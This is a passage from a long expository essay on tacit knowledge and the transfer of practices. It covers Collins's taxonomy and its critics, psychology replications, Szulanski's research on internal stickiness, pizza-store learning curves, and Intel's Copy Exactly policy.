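In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced his five kinds with three, according to what prevents people from stating the knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is unstated because of how people deal with one another. For example, someone may be keeping a secret or may not realize what a colleague needs to know. Collins held that people can make this knowledge explicit, at least a bit at a time. He acknowledged that much of what the laser builders had failed to share was of this kind, and that his earlier writings had mixed up the three kinds of tacit knowledge. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the doctor and researcher Stephen Henry gave the example of a doctor who is running late and fails to notice that the patient is annoyed. Either of them could have mentioned it. When Henry and his colleagues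 showed doctors and patients videos of their own appointments, most of their comments concerned things they had not noticed at the time.

Somatic tacit knowledge is unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they learned. Collins believed that science could in principle explain such skills, and that engineers could build machines to perform the same tasks. He counted both explanation and mechanization as ways of making knowledge explicit, along with expanding an instruction and converting it into another form. Even a full explanation might help a learner as little as Polanyi's formula helps a beginner ride a bicycle.

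Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. It includes judgments that depend on context, such as whether a remark is rude. One of Henry's patients could easily say that she was pleased with her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one, but Henry doubted that anyone could write a formula that predicts which doctors patients will find kind. Henry thought that even massive supercomputers could never make collective knowledge fully explicit. Collins was more careful and said only that nobody can foresee how to do it. He allowed that a genius might explain social life tomorrow, and he has since returned to the question for language models.

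Most work draws on all three kinds. Collins used the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge of what people in that society expect of bread. He thought nobody had separated the three kinds before because they usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. In each case, the learner has to spend time with someone who has the knowledge.

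### Cycling alone and cycling in traffic

The Chicago Reference summary of the book describes cycling as a mixture of somatic and collective knowledge. On an empty path, the somatic part dominates. Human riders are too slow to use Polanyi's formula, but Collins pointed out that a robot with faster reactions might manage it. He also used the example of cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth. A bicycle there would take roughly two and a half times as long to topple, so a rider would have more time to think. The formula would be the same, which supports Collins's view that the obstacle lies in the rider's body.

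Even riding a bicycle alone involves some relational tacit knowledge. A parent could tell a child in one sentence that balancing is easier at a moderate speed than at a crawl, but the parent may forget to mention it and the child may not think to ask.

In traffic, the cyclist also has to understand other people. She must judge whether a driver has seen her, whether a wave means "go ahead," and how firmly she can claim her place in the lane without seeming aggressive. Some of this depends on traffic law and the rest on local custom. EBSCO makes the same distinction for motorists, classing the ability to drive as somatic knowledge and getting through rush hour in New York as collective. A good cyclist who moves abroad can still balance but may need weeks to learn how people there behave at junctions. A robot programmed only to balance would lack this knowledge, but driverless taxis already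 carry passengers through traffic in some cities, so machines must be able to reproduce at least part of it.

The classification is useful to anyone copying a practice because each kind of tacit knowledge calls for a different approach. Asking better questions can uncover relational knowledge. Somatic knowledge requires practice or a suitable machine, and people pick up collective knowledge by taking part in the life of the organization.

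### Disputes over the book

The philosopher Charles Lowney reviewed the book alongside Henry. In *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit* (2011), he accepted much of the book, including the claim that machines lack tacit knowledge, but wanted to combine it with Polanyi's account of the process of knowing. He also gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, and observed that a martial artist's body may respond creatively to an unfamiliar blow, a skill that did not look merely physical. Collins replied that no craft involves only one kind of tacit knowledge. He argued that a fighter's reflexes are somatic, but shared rules determine what counts as a proper move; otherwise the fighter could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat.

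They also disagreed over Polanyi's statement that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable. Collins had written that the statement was evidently wrong, and Lowney took him to mean that a machine converting one pattern into another has wholly explicit knowledge. Collins replied that he had been joking about the word "unthinkable." He agreed that patterns mean nothing until someone interprets them, which puts him close to Polanyi on this point.

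A deeper objection came from the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013), who argued in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Collins had classified tasks instead of knowledge. If an engineer builds a machine that types, nothing changes in a skilled typist's mind or fingers, but on Collins's account her knowledge becomes less tacit. Thornton called this "action at a distance." He blamed it on Collins's use of "strings" to define the explicit. Strings are any physical things that carry patterns, from printed words to marks left by waves on a beach. If Collins had contrasted tacit knowledge with what people can put into words, whether the typist's knowledge was tacit would depend on the typist.

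Thornton is right that the two questions differ. A firm that wants to automate typing needs to know whether a machine can do the task, while a firm that trains typists needs to know what its typists can explain. Collins had already admitted in his 2011 reply that he wanted to treat knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people, yet also held that only humans know things, and had not found a satisfactory way to say both. Henry's milder criticism was that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the person relying on it, and that studies of knowing and of knowledge should complement each other.

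Thornton also raised a difficulty about the lasers. Scientists who copied a working model gave their own laser a short top lead without realizing that the length mattered. If nobody knew that it mattered, it is hard to say who had the tacit knowledge. The useful feature seems to have passed from one laboratory to another in the laser itself, without anyone at either laboratory knowing its importance.

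Other critics concentrated on the boundaries of the three kinds. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, focused on relational knowledge because cases such as secrets blur the line between tacit and explicit, though Collins considered this kind the least interesting theoretically. A recipe that one baker knows by heart and hides from another is explicit to the first. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) questioned both the definition and the name of the relational kind. It seems best to say for whom knowledge is tacit and when. Collins could accept this, since he saw no puzzle in knowledge being tacit one day and explicit the next.

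Turner (2013) rejected the idea of collective tacit knowledge. He argued that the case for it confuses a claim about what understanding logically requires with a factual claim about what groups possess. He proposed that people's capacities for understanding can be fully social without depending on collective knowledge. On a view like his, two cyclists may cope with the same junction through different habits, each formed by dealing with other road users. This view is simpler, and it would explain why long-standing colleagues sometimes discover that they have understood a rule differently. The practical advice for newcomers hardly changes, because they still have to learn by dealing with the people who are there.

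Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, saw a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism in his other work, and asked whether his examples supported his conclusions. Everyone agreed on what a working laser does, so Collins could say that know-how had failed to pass. But when he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, physicists were still arguing over whether a good detector should detect anything. To tell whether an experiment had been done properly, they needed to know the right result, which only a proper experiment could give them. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and where it applies, an observer cannot easily tell a missing skill from a false claim.

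### Replication in psychology

Psychologists have faced that problem since the early 2010s, when several well-known findings failed to replicate. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that set out to repeat earlier studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed all 16 lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, and observed six of the projects.

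Many of the replicators expected to follow a recipe. One thought she only had to move the original tasks to a newer version of the software. The replicators soon found that the instructions were vague, and many had to consult the original authors. One researcher praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. The newer habit of publishing every protocol and dataset did not remove the problem. A laboratory manager working on recent multi-site studies still had to contact the people who wrote the protocols, and for one study he went through the text with them on a video call.

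Running the experiments also took skill. In one study, an assistant had to be strict and cold so that participants would feel stressed. She learned by copying her supervisor and practicing. The supervisor liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants first. Another researcher told her assistant to practice on a roommate to get a feel for the eye-tracking equipment.

These observations support Collins's claim that written instructions are rarely enough, but they also suggest that much of the missing knowledge was relational, since an email or a call often supplied it without a week in the other laboratory. The stress experiment is a better example of knowledge that is hard to convey in writing, because someone can read the instruction to be "strict and cold" and still find it difficult to do convincingly.

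Unlike Collins's physicists, the psychologists tried to prevent disagreement by deciding what would count as success and registering their decisions before collecting data. In one project, the original study had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted. The team argued over whether 50% or 75% would count as a successful replication and chose 75%, partly to satisfy future reviewers. Members of one multi-site team still disagreed over whether to call the study replicated, even though they agreed about their data, because some had come to think the registered criteria were too strict. Replicators who failed to find the original effect seldom drew conclusions about whether the phenomenon was real, which Collins had expected to be the central question in replication disputes.

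Brenninkmeijer and colleagues did not compare teams that consulted the original authors with teams that relied on documents alone, so they could not measure how much the contact improved the results. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* gives a rough indication from its reanalysis of a large set of psychology replications. The replicators had rated beforehand how much expertise each study would take. Where they expected to need moderate expertise or more, most of the effects they found were close to zero, with a few medium or large ones. The original results had shown no such difference between studies needing more expertise and those needing less. Missing skill could explain this pattern, but so could a greater share of false findings among the more delicate experiments. Many of the original authors had helped to design the replications, so if skill was missing, their advice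 did not supply enough of it.

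## Szulanski's evidence on why good practices do not spread inside firms

Companies that compare their own factories or offices often find large differences in performance. Units of the same company ought to learn from each other more easily than Collins's physicists, who worked for separate laboratories, some of which competed, because the units answer to the same top management and have fewer legal reasons for secrecy. In *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer*, a profile of the management scholar Gabriel Szulanski by the business school INSEAD, a senior vice president at Xerox remarks: "You can see a high-performance factory or office, but it just doesn't spread." Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) reports that he frequently found one unit performing twice as well as another that did comparable work, and that the widest gap he found was ten to one.

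Szulanski studied this internal stickiness by looking at transfers of "best practice," in which a firm replicates a practice that one unit performs better than its other units and better than any outside alternative the firm knows of. He avoided the word "diffusion" because it suggests that practices spread gradually through a company. He treated each transfer as a distinct event between one source and one recipient, with an outcome that depends partly on who the recipient is.

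### Measuring stickiness by cost or by trouble

The innovation scholar Eric von Hippel had already applied the word "sticky" to information. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), he defined stickiness as the extra spending needed to move a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. He deliberately included every cause of that spending. Information may be sticky because nobody can state it, there is a lot of it, the person who wants it lacks the background to use it, or the owner charges for it.

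Transferring know-how can be expensive even when both sides want it to succeed. Von Hippel cited the economist David Teece, who studied 26 international technology transfers in which both sides cooperated fully. Teece measured the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how, excluding know-how contained in the machines and blueprints. This cost averaged 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

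Szulanski thought cost was a poor measure of how difficult a transfer is. A firm rarely knows what a transfer would have cost without difficulty, so it cannot tell how much of the actual cost was due to difficulty. Two equally expensive problems may also differ in kind. Staff can solve one by following a contingency plan, while the other forces senior managers to drop what they are doing and look for a solution. People remember the second as harder. He therefore measured stickiness by the number of problems that fell outside the firm's normal routines and required improvised solutions, which he called the eventfulness of a transfer. Eventfulness has the same baseline everywhere, because people have nothing to remark on when a transfer is easy.

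The two measures can give different results. Suppose a company spends a year and a large budget training the staff of a new plant, and everything goes to plan. The knowledge is very sticky by von Hippel's measure but hardly sticky by Szulanski's. A firm deciding whether a transfer is worth the money needs von Hippel's measure. Szulanski's is more useful for finding where the firm struggles to manage transfers, although it also depends on what the people involved consider remarkable.

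### One practice in four stages

A company that rents out construction machinery might have a northern depot that gets a returned excavator ready for the next customer in one day and a harbor depot that takes three. The northern drivers inspect each machine before they collect it and phone in any faults, so the mechanics can order parts and plan their work before it arrives. The company would like the harbor depot to do the same.

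Szulanski divided such a transfer into initiation, implementation, ramp-up and integration. Initiation covers everything that leads to the decision to transfer the practice. Someone at head office may notice the gap in turnaround times, or the harbor manager may look for help. The company then has to find out how the northern depot gets its results and whether the practice would suit the harbor, which can take months. Initiation is sticky if the northern staff cannot identify what makes them fast, or if nobody can rank the depots fairly, perhaps because the harbor rents out more complicated machines.

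Implementation runs from the decision to the first day of use. The harbor depot might send two mechanics north for training while the northern dispatcher helps rewrite the inspection form to cover cranes. This stage goes badly if the harbor depot cannot spare the mechanics or makes needless changes against the advice of people who know the practice. Sometimes the source does much of the recipient's work.

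Ramp-up begins on the first day of use and lasts until the results are satisfactory. The harbor depot will probably use the practice badly at first. A newly trained driver may quit, leaving the depot to train a replacement in a hurry. The drivers may report every fault promptly, but the mechanics may then find that the local parts supplier delivers only once a week.

Sending more information in advance would not prevent all such surprises, because nobody knows which of the countless facts about a site will matter. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 failures in machines that assembled circuit boards. The factory was a two- to three-hour drive from the development laboratory. Engineers watched a machine malfunction at the factory, took the test results back to the laboratory, and often had to return for more. On average, the work moved from one site to the other about twice for each problem.

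Integration starts once the harbor depot has reached a satisfactory turnaround time. The practice gradually becomes routine, and new employees learn it as the normal way of working. Stopgaps, such as having a clerk phone every driver because half forget to report, can also become habits. If the staff still doubt the point of inspecting machines at the customer's site, they may abandon the practice in the first busy month.

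### Nine possible barriers

Szulanski drew nine possible causes of stickiness from earlier research and grouped them by whether they concerned the knowledge, the source, the recipient or the context.

The barriers in the knowledge itself are causal ambiguity and lack of proof. Causal ambiguity means not knowing which features of a practice produce its results. The economists Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt described a severe form in 1982, in which nobody can determine why an attempt to reproduce a practice succeeded or failed. The northern depot may credit its speed to its inspection form when the real reason is that several of its drivers used to be mechanics. Causal ambiguity can come from tacit skill or from features of the new site that nobody fully understands. Von Hippel quoted one of Collins's interviewees on why a gravitational-wave detector is hard to copy. The critical detail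 might be that a technician always weighs down freshly glued parts with a copy of a physics journal, which nobody thinks to mention. Lack of proof is a simpler barrier, because other units have little reason to try a practice with no record of success.

The source may lack motivation. Its staff may fear losing a privileged position, feel that the company has not rewarded them for a hard-won success, or not have time to help. Even a willing source may seem unreliable. If the harbor staff doubt the northern manager's competence or suspect him of a hidden agenda, they are likely to challenge his advice.

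The recipient may lack motivation too. Reluctance to accept outside ideas, which managers call "not invented here" syndrome, can lead people to drag their feet, pretend to agree, or quietly sabotage the new practice. Even a motivated recipient may lack absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that this depends largely on what the recipient already knows, including basic skills, a shared vocabulary, and lessons from its own research and production. Von Hippel gave the example of artists who want to make pictures with fractals but receive a program written for mathematicians. Either someone must rewrite the program for the artists, or the artists must learn some mathematics. A recipient also needs retentive capacity, the ability to keep a new practice going until it becomes routine.

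The last group concerns the context. Szulanski called an organization barren if its structure, systems and attitudes discourage transfers. In such a company, a unit may lose status by admitting a problem, or managers may find it hard to justify the cost of visiting another site. In an arduous relationship, communication between source and recipient is laborious and distant. This is especially harmful when the knowledge is partly tacit, because passing it on may take many conversations.

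Belonging to the same company does not guarantee an easy relationship or a shared vocabulary. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *Knowledge and Organization*, argued that people share knowledge most readily with those who do the same kind of work, so a technician may have more in common with technicians at other firms than with her own chief executive. For example, Xerox's research center developed the graphical user interface, with its windows and icons, but Apple and later Microsoft made most of the money from it. Because the same knowledge failed to move within Xerox but moved easily to Apple, whether it was tacit or explicit cannot fully explain what happened. Brown and Duguid therefore saw absorptive capacity as depending on people's work setting as well as their individual ability.

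### The 1996 survey

More than 60 companies showed interest in Szulanski's survey, and eight took part in full, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. He asked them to choose transfers of important practices between comparable units, preferably transfers that had caused some difficulty. He excluded practices that one person could carry out alone, because he wanted ones that resembled Nelson and Winter's routines. The companies supplied 122 transfers of 38 practices, among them software development procedures, drawing standards, and upward appraisal, in which employees assess their managers.

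Szulanski sent questionnaires about each transfer to the source, the recipient and a third party. He received 271 back (61%), with 110 from sources, 101 from recipients and 60 from third parties. Hearing from all sides was useful because a source may blame a recipient's slow learning for problems that the recipient blames on poor teaching. For most questions, people responded to a statement on a five-point scale from "Yes!" to "No!". He used the answers to calculate a score for each of the nine barriers and for five measures of stickiness, one for difficulties at each of the four stages and one for delays, overspending and disappointment with the outcome.

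To relate nine possible causes to five measures of trouble, he used a method called canonical correlation. It starts by putting all the scores on a common scale, and then combines each set into a weighted total:

B = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

T = t₁y₁ + t₂y₂ + … + t₅y₅

Here the x's are the barrier scores, the y's are the stickiness scores, and the b's and t's are the weights. A computer finds the weights that make B and T rise and fall together as closely as possible. The canonical correlation is the correlation between these two totals, and would be 1 if they moved together perfectly. The weight on a barrier is how much B changes when that barrier's score rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) and the other eight stay the same.

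Szulanski obtained a canonical correlation of 0.87, with the following weights on the barriers.

| Group | Barrier | Weight | Example of what the questionnaire covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Causal ambiguity | 0.34 | Whether people could explain a failure precisely, even afterward |
| Knowledge | Unproven practice | 0.09 | Whether there was solid proof that the practice helped |
| Source | Lack of motivation | 0.05 | Whether the source saw a benefit in training the recipient's staff |
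| Source | Doubtful reliability | 0.09 | Whether the source had a hidden agenda |
| Recipient | Lack of motivation | 0.18 | Whether the recipient saw a benefit in planning the transfer |
| Recipient | Lack of absorptive capacity | 0.53 | Whether the recipient had the skills to implement the practice |
| Recipient | Lack of retentive capacity | −0.25 | Whether the recipient regularly retrained its staff |
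| Context | Barren organization | 0.10 | Whether staff could easily justify time spent visiting other units |
| Context | Arduous relationship | 0.33 | How easily the source and the recipient communicated |

Lack of absorptive capacity, causal ambiguity and an arduous relationship had the largest weights. Szulanski classed all three as knowledge barriers, including the relationship because the recipient obtains knowledge through it. Managers usually blamed jealousy between divisions, weak incentives and resistance to change instead. The strategy scholar Michael Porter had likewise argued that units would not work together unless the company's rewards gave them reason to. In the survey, an increase in a recipient's lack of absorptive capacity counted about three times as much as an equal increase in its lack of motivation. Szulanski concluded that organizations may fail to learn from themselves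 more because they do not know how than because they do not want to.

A correlation of 0.87 means the two totals share about three-quarters of their variation. This overstates how well the barriers explain stickiness, because the analysis set the weights in T to make the match as close as possible. The barriers' total accounted for about 45% of the variation in the five stickiness measures themselves, and adding further pairs of totals raised this to about 55%. That is still a strong relationship for a survey of this kind.

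The negative weight on retentive capacity was a surprise. Taken literally, it implies that recipients had more trouble if they were better at keeping practices going. Szulanski's respondents described transfers four to eight months after the first day of use, and he suggested that they were partly reporting how well the recipient held on to old practices it had to unlearn. The harbor depot's well-drilled way of handling returns would then be an obstacle. The method may also have produced the negative sign because several barriers overlap. A unit with good retentive capacity, which measures its performance regularly and has a clear focal point for the practice, would probably also score well on absorptive capacity. When two scores rise and fall together, the separate weight on either can be misleading.

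### Weaknesses in the evidence

The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, because many people had skipped questions about delays, costs and satisfaction. These 87 may cover fewer than 87 transfers, since up to three people described each one. Choosing 14 weights to fit so few cases tends to exaggerate the correlation. Szulanski therefore repeated the analysis without the outcome measure, which let him use 142 questionnaires. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.84, and the three largest barriers kept their order. The smaller weights changed, and he cautioned that the sample might be too small to make them stable. The gap between the weights for the recipient's motivation (0.18) and the source's (0.05) therefore means little.

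A more serious problem is that the same people rated both the barriers and the difficulties, and some of the questions were very similar. The score for causal ambiguity depended partly on whether people knew why an action led to a result, and the score for difficulty during initiation depended partly on whether the source could easily explain its superior results. A recipient counted as having absorptive capacity if it had the necessary skills and technical competence, and as having an easier implementation if it knew what to ask and could recognize its requirements. Some of the correlation may therefore come from asking for nearly the same judgment twice.

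The outcome measure is less open to this objection, because people can check whether a transfer ran late or over budget. However, its weight in the total stickiness score was only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for difficulties during integration and 0.30 each for initiation and implementation. The high correlation therefore reflects people's memories of the process more than missed deadlines. When Szulanski analyzed the five measures separately, the barriers accounted for 40% to 51% of the variation in each, so the relationship with outcomes did not depend entirely on the other four measures.

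Szulanski acknowledged that the survey also could not establish causes. A transfer that goes badly may sour a good relationship and make a competent recipient look incapable, and everyone who answered already knew how the first months had gone. He also acknowledged that abandoned and very troubled transfers had been hard to find. This matters for his conclusion about motivation because a source that refuses to help, or a recipient that refuses to listen, may stop a transfer before the first day of use. The transfers that remain will make unwillingness seem less important than it is.

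### Stages and timing

Combining the five measures of stickiness also hides differences between stages. Szulanski (2000), in *The Process of Knowledge Transfer*, went back to the 122 transfers to look for them. He expected factors that affect the opportunity for a transfer to best predict difficulty during initiation, and factors that affect how well people carry it out to matter more later. For example, doubts about the northern depot's figures could keep the harbor depot from deciding to copy it, while a shortage of trained mechanics would cause trouble once the work began.

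According to a summary in Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, absorptive capacity was the most important predictor of difficulty during implementation. But motivation and the perceived reliability of the source were significant barriers in each of the first three stages, so they mattered more than the 1996 weights suggest. High motivation could also make matters worse during ramp-up, when a recipient might turn away outside help or make unnecessary changes out of pride in its new practice. A company that rewards the harbor manager for enthusiasm might therefore start quickly but have a difficult first month.

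With two colleagues, Szulanski later studied at what stage of a transfer a company should use the methods that convey tacit knowledge best. *Overcoming Stickiness* (2016) covers 2,711 uses of transfer methods in 116 transfers of 37 practices. "Front-loading" means giving people more opportunity to exchange tacit knowledge during initiation than during implementation. It made transfers less difficult when causal ambiguity was high, but more difficult when the source and recipient had an arduous relationship.

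The first result makes sense if people need to see a poorly understood practice at work before they can decide what they are copying. The harbor mechanics might notice on an early visit that the northern drivers are unusually good at diagnosing faults, which they could not learn from the inspection form. The second result may mean that people who do not get along need a settled plan before they can work closely together. If a company's depots understand the practice poorly and also get along badly, the two results imply conflicting approaches, and the company may have to repair the relationship first.

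These later results do not independently confirm the first survey. The 2000 article used the same 122 transfers, and the 2016 sample also came from eight companies and is so similar in size that it probably overlaps heavily with the first. Jensen and Szulanski's *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, which found that adapting a practice made cross-border transfers harder, also analyzed 122 transfers, and these probably overlap heavily too. Evidence gathered elsewhere by other methods is a better check.

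### Learning across pizza stores

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied weekly production records, rather than opinions, from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania over a year and a half. The stores belonged to the same chain, but ten franchisees owned them. As the stores gained experience, the cost of making each pizza fell significantly.

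Darr and colleagues found that a store's costs fell as other stores with the same owner gained experience, even after allowing for its own experience, as one would expect if the stores learned from one another. They did not find this pattern among stores with different owners, so a shared brand and franchisor were evidently not enough to spread what individual stores had learned by doing the work.

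They also found that this knowledge faded quickly. A simple way to represent such fading is

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

where Kₜ is a store's stock of experience in week t, qₜ is the number of pizzas it makes that week, and λ is the fraction of its earlier experience that survives from one week to the next. If λ were 0.9, a store that closed for ten weeks would reopen with only about 35% of its former stock. (The value 0.9 is an illustration.) Rapid fading fits Nelson and Winter's claim that organizations remember by doing. It also makes slow transfers less worthwhile, because the source may lose part of what it knows before the recipient has learned it.

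The difference between owners is harder to interpret. Stores with a common owner may share managers who meet often and know each other's problems, which would support Szulanski's emphasis on relationships. But their owner also profits from improvements at all of them, whereas a franchisee who helps someone else's store gains little and may be helping a competitor. Ownership changes both contact and incentives, so either could explain the result. Much of the knowledge may also have been too local to use elsewhere. Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, proposed that what owners learn from experience is often tacit, specific to their circumstances and valuable mainly nearby. This could explain some of the pattern if each owner's stores were close together, but all 36 stores were in one part of one state.

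### The case for incentives

Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to transfer best practices and were already trying to do so. This was a sensible way to find transfers to study, but it probably left out the companies where motivation was lowest. Similarly, someone who studied only professional basketball players would find that height seemed to matter little, because nearly all of them are tall. The survey can therefore show that willing units still struggle to transfer practices, but not how much motivation matters in companies generally.

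His classification of the barriers also favored his conclusion. Only one of the three questions behind the "arduous relationship" score concerned ease of communication. The other two concerned whether the source and the recipient sought collaboration, merely accepted it, or avoided it if they could, which many managers would call motivation. If they are right, one of the three largest barriers is partly motivational, and the contrast between knowledge and motivation is less sharp. The objection does not apply to the other two, absorptive capacity and causal ambiguity.

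An experiment can separate the two influences better than a survey. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) tested ways to get employees of a sales company to learn from one another. They encouraged some employees to discuss their sales techniques with a randomly chosen partner in short, structured meetings. They offered other pairs a reward for raising their joint sales, and gave a third group both the meetings and the reward. The reward alone raised sales only while it lasted. The meetings raised average sales by more than 15%, and the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Employees whose partners were high performers gained the most, which suggests that they were learning, not just working harder. Adding the reward to the meetings made little further difference.

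This experiment is stronger evidence than Szulanski's that knowledge can fail to spread for reasons other than weak rewards. But it comes from one company, and a sales technique that one person can pick up in conversation is much simpler than the coordinated practices in his survey. The experiment also tested only one kind of incentive, a reward for joint sales. It did not test whether managers would hold such meetings if their own pay depended on keeping everyone on the phone.

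Although Szulanski contrasted knowledge with motivation, his practical advice was more moderate. He objected to using incentives alone and urged companies to spend more on their units' ability to learn, on closer relationships and on understanding their own practices. But managers need a reason to spend that money. At the harbor depot, training the mechanics takes them away from machines that customers are waiting to rent, and a manager whose bonus depends on this month's rentals will put it off. When the company attempts a transfer years later, the problem will look like a lack of absorptive capacity, even though poor incentives helped cause it.

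## Copying a working example without understanding it

Firms can often reproduce a practice despite causal ambiguity, that is, without knowing why the practice works. Many keep a working site as a template and copy it as closely as they can, including features whose purpose nobody knows. They compare the copy's results with the original's, track down the differences, and start making changes only when the copy performs as well. Some of Collins's laser builders copied the short lead of a working laser without realizing that its length mattered.

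### Replication as a strategy

Winter and Szulanski's *Replication as strategy* (2001) examined companies that grow by opening many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. Such companies were active in more than 60 industries, but scholars had paid them little attention and tended to assume that they were just exploiting a simple formula. Winter and Szulanski thought this assumption overlooked the work of finding the formula.

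*Replication as Strategy* describes an exploration phase, in which a company creates and refines its business model, and then an exploitation phase, in which it stabilizes the model and reproduces it on a large scale. Ideally, the company would reproduce the "Arrow core," a term that alludes to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on information. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) explains the core as the full and correct specification of the features that matter and can be replicated, together with the settings that suit them best. In practice, a company has only a template that approximates the core. A successful store also has features that make no difference and others that help only in its location.

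The machinery rental company could use its first few new depots to learn which features belong in the core. It might begin by copying everything about the northern depot, including the inspection form, the drivers who used to be mechanics, and the parts supplier around the corner. If the new depot also gets excavators ready in a day, the company has copied enough, though it still does not know which features it needed. Suppose a third depot cannot find drivers trained as mechanics and takes two days, while a fourth has a distant supplier and still takes one. This suggests that the company needs drivers with that training but can do without a nearby supplier. Each comparison is weak evidence because the depots differ in other ways too, so the company would need several before it dropped a feature from the standard. If it expands too early, it will repeat the first depot's mistakes at every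 new depot.

In *Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (2007), Jensen and Szulanski followed Rank Xerox for eight years, through three successive transfer efforts in 15 European countries, to find out whether templates help. They described the case as a naturally occurring repeated-treatment study, in which an organization takes up a method, drops it and takes it up again for its own reasons. If results rise and fall with the method, growing experience alone is unlikely to explain them. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that firms without a working example find it much harder to get the results they want. He suggested that having one may increase effectiveness by around 30% to 50%, but this was a remark in an interview, not a precise measurement.

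### Intel's Copy Exactly

For years before the chipmaker Intel adopted close copying, its engineers treated each transfer of a process from the development line to a factory as a chance to improve it with newer machines, different suppliers or better settings. Yields, the share of chips that work, fell so predictably after each transfer that staff named the dip in the graph the "Intel U." Intel (1998) explained the switch to close copying in its technology journal, mainly in an article by Chris McDonald.

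The second and third factories to receive Intel's one-micron process made many changes and then needed several months to catch up with the first, which had moved further ahead by then. With the next process, at 0.8 microns, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and reaching equivalent yields took about a year. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing and later became chairman, said that half a dozen plants nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment and recipes, so moving a product from one to another was nearly impossible.

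Intel's new rule required engineers to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it, unless copying was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming competitive benefit. They matched the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. An engineer could not use a different pump with fewer bends in the vacuum line just because the pressure would be the same. The two arrangements might give the same result under ideal conditions but behave differently as the equipment aged or its surroundings changed. Intel had reason to be careful, because the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect.

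Engineers compared the new factory with the development line at four levels.

| Level | What the engineers compared |
|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power, along with the equipment that supplied them |
| Results of each step | The thickness, resistance and composition of the layers on the chip |
| Modules | Test structures, such as capacitors and winding metal patterns |
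| Finished product | The characteristics of the chips themselves |

They applied statistical tests at each level and moved to the next only after the factory passed. If it failed, they had to find the cause, and they were not supposed to compensate by adjusting something else. For example, if a layer comes out too thin because the chamber is too cool, running the machine for longer would restore the thickness, but the layer may still differ in some way that nobody is measuring.

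Engineers from both sites audited both lines and wrote a plan to correct every difference they found. For the first machine of each type, they also filled in a form, reviewed by managers, that listed its differences from the original and the risks they posed. The sites worked from the same documents. Anyone could still propose an improvement, but every site had to introduce it at the same time, usually within a week.

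Intel reported that two new factories making 0.5-micron chips matched the development line's yields and that all three lines then improved together. Intel could move products between the factories with almost no new testing, and many customers no longer insisted on their own lengthy checks.

The method required audits, committees and training for suppliers, though Intel's article does not give its total cost. It also took away much of the plant managers' authority. When Barrett announced the policy to 21 senior manufacturing executives, one asked whether they would get to vote. Barrett replied that they would, and that he had 22 votes. Engineers who had been trained to make improvements and rewarded for them now had to aim for a perfect copy. Barrett admitted that the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to tune their own plant. A factory may therefore run less well,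 at least for a while, than its own engineers could make it run.

According to Barrett, the factories eventually had the same paint and tiles. The 1998 article warned against wasting money on matching features that do not affect the process. This sensible advice is hard to follow for a firm that does not know which features matter, and copying the paint may be cheaper than proving that it makes no difference.

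Nearly all of this evidence comes from Intel. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, also blamed uncontrolled innovation by engineers for limiting output, but he worked at Intel too. Intel did not run a matching group of factories under the old policy, and it made other changes in the same period. After touring Japanese factories in the mid-1980s, it trained the entire company in statistical process control, and Barrett said that manufacturing had improved dramatically by about 1990. That training probably explains part of the progress since the 1980s. However, Intel's engineers were still analyzing the trouble with the 0.8-micron process in December 1991, after much of the training, so close copying probably explains a good part of why later transfers went more smoothly.

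### How small errors add up

A simple calculation shows why Intel worried about pipes and hoses. Suppose a practice has n features and works only if all of them are right. If staff copy each feature correctly with probability p, and an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the probability that the whole copy works is

P = pⁿ

If staff copy each of 50 features correctly with probability 0.98, then P, the probability that the copy works, is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Staff get 49 of the 50 features right on average, yet nearly two-thirds of the copies fail. For 90% of copies to work, staff would have to copy each feature correctly about 99.8% of the time.

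Most practices tolerate more errors than this. If only ten of the features are essential, the copy works about 82% of the time. Errors may also cluster, perhaps because one badly trained team makes most of them, and then more copies will be free of errors than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every feature is either right or wrong and that nobody corrects anything afterward. But the list of 50 may leave out a feature that matters.

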